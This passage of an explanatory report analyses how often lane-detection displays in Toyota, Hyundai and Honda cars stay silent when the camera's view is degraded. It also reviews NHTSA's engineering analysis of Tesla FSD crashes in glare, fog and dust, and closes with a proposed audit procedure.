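The chance that the markings were degraded is therefore 0.039 ÷ (0.039 + 0.007), or about 85 percent. The same calculation for other patterns shows that the result depends heavily on openpilot.

| Display | Openpilot's confidence | Hard steering | Chance that the markings were degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
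| Not detected | Low | Yes | 99 percent |
| Detected | Low | No | 85 percent |
| Not detected | Adequate | No | 6 percent |
| Detected | Adequate | No | 1 percent |

The method assumes that the signals' errors are independent for any given state of the markings. As described earlier, errors shared by the two cameras may make the display's estimated sensitivity too high. The team did not check for errors shared by openpilot and the driver's steering, although as bends tighten, openpilot's confidence falls and drivers steer harder.

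A direct count doesn't use the steering signal, but it assumes openpilot is always right. By that count, the display showed "not detected" in 1,818 of the 4,054 low-confidence seconds, or 45 percent, close to the model's estimate of 47 percent. The model's estimate also changed little when the team set openpilot's threshold anywhere between 30 and 70 percent.

### How often the display stayed silent

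A silent second is a second when the display shows "detected" while openpilot's confidence is low. An episode is a run of at least two low-confidence seconds.

| | All cars | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" | 47 percent | 46 percent | 44 percent | 79 percent |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 34 to 62 | 20 to 67 | 33 to 63 | 75 to 89 |
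| Episodes with no "not detected" reading | 50 percent | 50 percent | 54 percent | 10 percent |
| Silent seconds per hour of driving | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

When the display responded to an episode, it usually did so at once, with a median delay of 0 seconds (1 second for Honda). In half of the episodes the display never changed, so slow reporting is not the main fault. Some of the immediate responses may be coincidence, because a display that already read "not detected" when an episode began counts as having no delay.

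Honda's lead is large, but it comes from one model and 80 clips, none of them on wet roads. The makes also drove on different routes. Honda's signal may also be easier to match with openpilot's because it is a continuous probability, to which the team applied a 50 percent threshold, as it did to openpilot's confidence. Toyota's signal is a simple state that may also depend on rules about when to change the display. Still, Honda's figures suggest that a production car can report much more of its poor perception than most of these cars do.

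### What a "not detected" reading is worth

The value of a reading depends on how common degraded markings are:

share of "not detected" readings that are right = sensitivity × *p* ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of seconds with degraded markings. In the team's difficult clips, *p* was 13 percent, which gives the 30 percent worked out earlier. If only 2 percent of seconds were degraded on an ordinary commute, the result would be

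0.47 × 0.02 ÷ (0.47 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.98) = 0.009 ÷ 0.166 ≈ 6 percent

The table applies the same calculation to each make.

| Make | Specificity | Readings that are right in the study | Readings that would be right if 2 percent of seconds were degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Lexus | 75 percent | 24 percent | 4 percent |
| Hyundai | 89 percent | 40 percent | 8 percent |
| Honda | 98 percent | 67 percent | 45 percent |

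On ordinary roads, the Toyota and Hyundai systems differ mainly in how often they give false warnings. They flag similar shares of degraded seconds, but Toyota's display reads "not detected" in a quarter of the good seconds and Hyundai's in about a ninth. Both rates are high enough that a driver would soon learn to ignore the display.

In the study, a "detected" reading on the display was right 92 percent of the time. A driver who never looked at the display and assumed every second was good would have been right 87 percent of the time, so checking it adds only about 5 percentage points.

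### Faded, pale and covered lines

A useful display should read "not detected" more often as the lines get harder to see. The displays in the three makes do not do this consistently. The table shows the odds of a "not detected" reading relative to the odds with clear lines, adjusted for light, speed and other conditions. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be chance.

| Lines | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
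|---|---|---|---|
| Faded | 0.55 | 2.11* | 2.60* |
| Low-contrast | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1.92* |
| Covered | 3.54* | 1.54 | 0.38* |

Only Honda's display showed "not detected" clearly more often on both faded and low-contrast lines, but it showed this less often on covered ones. Hyundai's display showed "not detected" in 23 percent of seconds on faded lines, up from 14 percent on clear lines, while Toyota's showed it less often on faded lines than on clear ones. For all makes together, neither fading nor low contrast had a clear effect.

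Some of the other results are easier to explain. A 30 km/h increase in speed was associated with a fall in "not detected" readings from 20 to 13 percent, perhaps because faster roads tend to have better lines. The displays also showed "not detected" less often at night. This should happen on a dry road, because glass beads in the markings reflect headlights back towards the car, but for all makes combined the difference could be due to chance. Honda's display showed "not detected" in only one of 1,475 night-time seconds.

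### What the cars did during silent seconds

Most silent seconds happened while the driver was already steering. The team used the force on the steering wheel to separate these from the more worrying cases. Toyota's logs record when lane keeping is steering, and the driver's force is much lower at those times. The team set the threshold at each car's median force and applied it to all three makes, although it had checked the method only on Toyota.

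By this measure, the driver was in control in 78 percent of silent seconds. Two-thirds of those were in sharp turns, at a median speed of 29 km/h. Drivers turned the wheel hard after 27 percent of silent seconds, compared with 6 percent when the display and openpilot both detected the lane. But the difference disappeared once the team allowed for the steering that the road required. The data therefore contain no evidence that drivers had noticed the camera's trouble and were correcting for it.

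In the other 22 percent, or 48 seconds per hour, the driver was not in control. The team measured how much the car's position in the lane varied over the next 3 seconds. They compared this with seconds in which the driver was also not in control but the display and openpilot both detected the lane.

| Driver not in control | Both detect the lane | Silent second |
|---|---|---|
| Median variation in position (standard deviation) | 4.2 cm | 12.2 cm |
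| Cars that moved more than 50 cm sideways | 6 percent | 46 percent |
| The same, on straight roads only | 3 percent | 36 percent |

After adjustment for speed, bends and car model, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more after a silent second. In the 3.35-metre lane described earlier, a centred car has about 73 centimetres on each side, so moving 50 centimetres to one side leaves only about 23 centimetres there.

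It is unclear how much of this wander is real. The car's position is taken from openpilot's lane lines, which are noisier when openpilot's confidence is low, and by definition its confidence is low in every silent second. The team points out that the extra variation was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be most reliable. This is some evidence that the wander is real, but openpilot's confidence was still low in those seconds. Measuring the car's position with satellite positioning and a precise lane map would settle the question.

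The result is also based on only 500 silent seconds. Urban roads accounted for 59 percent of these and highways for 11 percent. The lines were low-contrast in 31 percent of the silent seconds, compared with 18 percent of all driving time. None of the silent seconds was on a wet road, so the study can't show what happens when heavy rain hides the lines while the display still reads "detected" and the driver is not steering.

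### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the second audit, PE24031, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the audit to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The case now covers nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 cars.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD in reduced visibility is involved in a fatal crash |
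| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report on the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins to develop an update to its degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens PE24031 |
| April 2025 | Tesla says a new way of processing camera data eliminates degradation from glare |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA closes PE24031 and opens EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests |

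In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. An alert that late is little help to a driver who needs at least 2 seconds to react. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

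Tesla's own analysis found that the update to its degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not that it would have prevented them. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate the update's benefit. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of crashes it might have affected could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent.

NHTSA is concerned about the system both before and after the update. When it opened the engineering analysis, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

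An investigation that starts from crashes can show that warnings failed, but not how often. If FSD detects fog and alerts the driver, who then takes over safely, there is no crash to report. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars have driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024, which the agency could use to calculate a crash rate per mile. To find the rate in fog or low sun, it would also need to know how many of those miles the cars drove in those conditions.

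### Why some crashes may be missing

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into late crash reports. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crash. Most concerned crashes that a carmaker had to report within one or five days of receiving notice. According to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*, Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem, which it said it had fixed. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, but that report was not necessarily late, because the deadline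 runs from when Tesla learned of the crash.

Severe crashes can be missing from automatic records for a different reason. A letter from Senator Markey's office points out that a crash may destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. If this happens often, the records will be least complete for the crashes that matter most. Police reports and insurance claims could help fill the gap, but they may not record whether FSD was on.

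### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the evidence needed to judge the warning system itself. It requests the number of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the software meant to detect poor visibility, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also requests the threshold, the amount of fog, glare and dust in the training and test data, and ten random examples of each condition that triggers the software.

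NHTSA's request about what Tesla gave up to reduce false detections also covers the false braking or slowing that these detections cause in reduced visibility. The request applies to every change Tesla made since April 2023 to reduce false detections. NHTSA sent it three days after closing its false-braking case.

All four counts are necessary. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 seconds of video, the camera's view is degraded in 2,000 of them, and engineers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms.

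| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds detected | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Degraded seconds missed | 400 | 800 |
| False alarms | 4,900 | 980 |
| Correct silences | 93,100 | 97,020 |
| Seconds classified correctly | 94.7 percent | 98.2 percent |
| Alarms that are right | 25 percent | 55 percent |

The software change cuts false alarms by 80 percent and improves overall accuracy, and a carmaker could truthfully announce both results. But it also misses twice as many degraded seconds as before, and each of those could be a silent failure. Whether the change makes driving safer depends on how many drivers had been ignoring the false alarms and how dangerous the extra misses are.

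### "Radar Saves Us" and Tesla's defence

During the first phase of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the related messages, test records and safety assessments, and to explain how the document relates to any design changes.

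The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that it almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title doesn't show which hazards, how many cases or what kind of radar Tesla examined. If the document compares performance in fog or glare, it would be strong evidence of what Tesla knew, but it would not show whether radar would have prevented these nine crashes.

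In messages to Electrek's editor, Musk defended the choice of cameras, arguing that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information and that cameras alone would probably be safer. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. The editor replied that it did. Even if Musk is right about ordinary radar, a camera-only car still has to detect when its cameras can't see.

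Tesla also argues that the driver is responsible. According to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, the company has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers that the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. This is a fair description of Level 2 driving, but it doesn't answer the complaint about alerts, because a driver who sees that the sun is low still can't tell how much of the road the camera can no longer detect.

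Tesla's full case may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that one earlier reply is confidential and has no public version.

### Since the August deadline

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency agreed the next day. The extension covers "Radar Saves Us", the alerts before each crash, the design of the alerts, and the trade-off between false braking and misses. Answers on the timing of alerts, the change of colour and chime, and the four counts were still due on 12 August.

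By early December 2026, none of these answers appeared to be public, and there was no sign of a recall or a decision to close the case. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina, reports that version 15 of FSD came out in November with adjusted speed control for bad weather. The article is only weak evidence that this change was made, and it doesn't show whether the change works. If the report is right, NHTSA will have to judge the new version separately from the ones involved in the nine crashes.

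### A repeatable audit

An independent tester could combine the strengths of the two audits. The following procedure checks a lane display. It also works for warnings about speed control and braking if the tester changes the definition of a degraded view.

1. **Define a degraded view before collecting data.** For lane keeping, it could mean that two trained people can't reliably mark the line in the camera image. For speed control, it could mean that the visible road is shorter than the stopping distance.
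2. **Record what the driver receives.** Film the dashboard and record its sounds as well as the car's internal signals, because a signal may change without any visible or audible effect.
3. **Drive every car on the same routes.** Include clear lines, worn lines and pale concrete, by day and night, on dry and wet roads, and in low sun. Drive some ordinary commutes too, to measure how common degraded views are.
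4. **Use independent references.** Mount a second camera, have people label a random sample of the video without seeing the dashboard, and measure the car's position with precise satellite positioning.
5. **Stage some failures on a closed track.** Put films of known density over the camera, or use artificial fog, so that the start of each degraded period is certain. The driver should be ready to brake and steer throughout.
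6. **Count episodes as well as seconds.** For each episode, record whether a warning came, how long it took, who was steering and how far the car moved.
7. **Investigate every crash and near miss.** List the alerts in that drive, whether each was visible or audible, and the time between the last alert and the impact. Include drives for which the automatic data are missing.
8. **Repeat the audit after each relevant software update.** Publish all four counts for the old and new versions on the same recordings.

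Honda's results are a reasonable first benchmark for a lane display because a production car achieved them, at least on dry roads. The false-reading figures below follow from the estimated specificity and share of degraded seconds.

| Measure | All cars in the study | Honda |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with no warning | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Median delay when a warning came | 0 s | 1 s |
| False "not detected" readings per hour | About 500 s | About 70 s |

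The tester needs about 96 independent episodes to estimate a share of silent episodes near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points. If each route gives five episodes with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the correction used for track tests raises this to about 173 episodes, or 35 routes. By the rule for clean test runs, 29 independent episodes in a row with a warning would show that fewer than 10 percent are silent. The tester needs separate sets of episodes for wet roads and low sun, because a car that warns reliably about faded paint may still give no warning when the sun blinds its camera.
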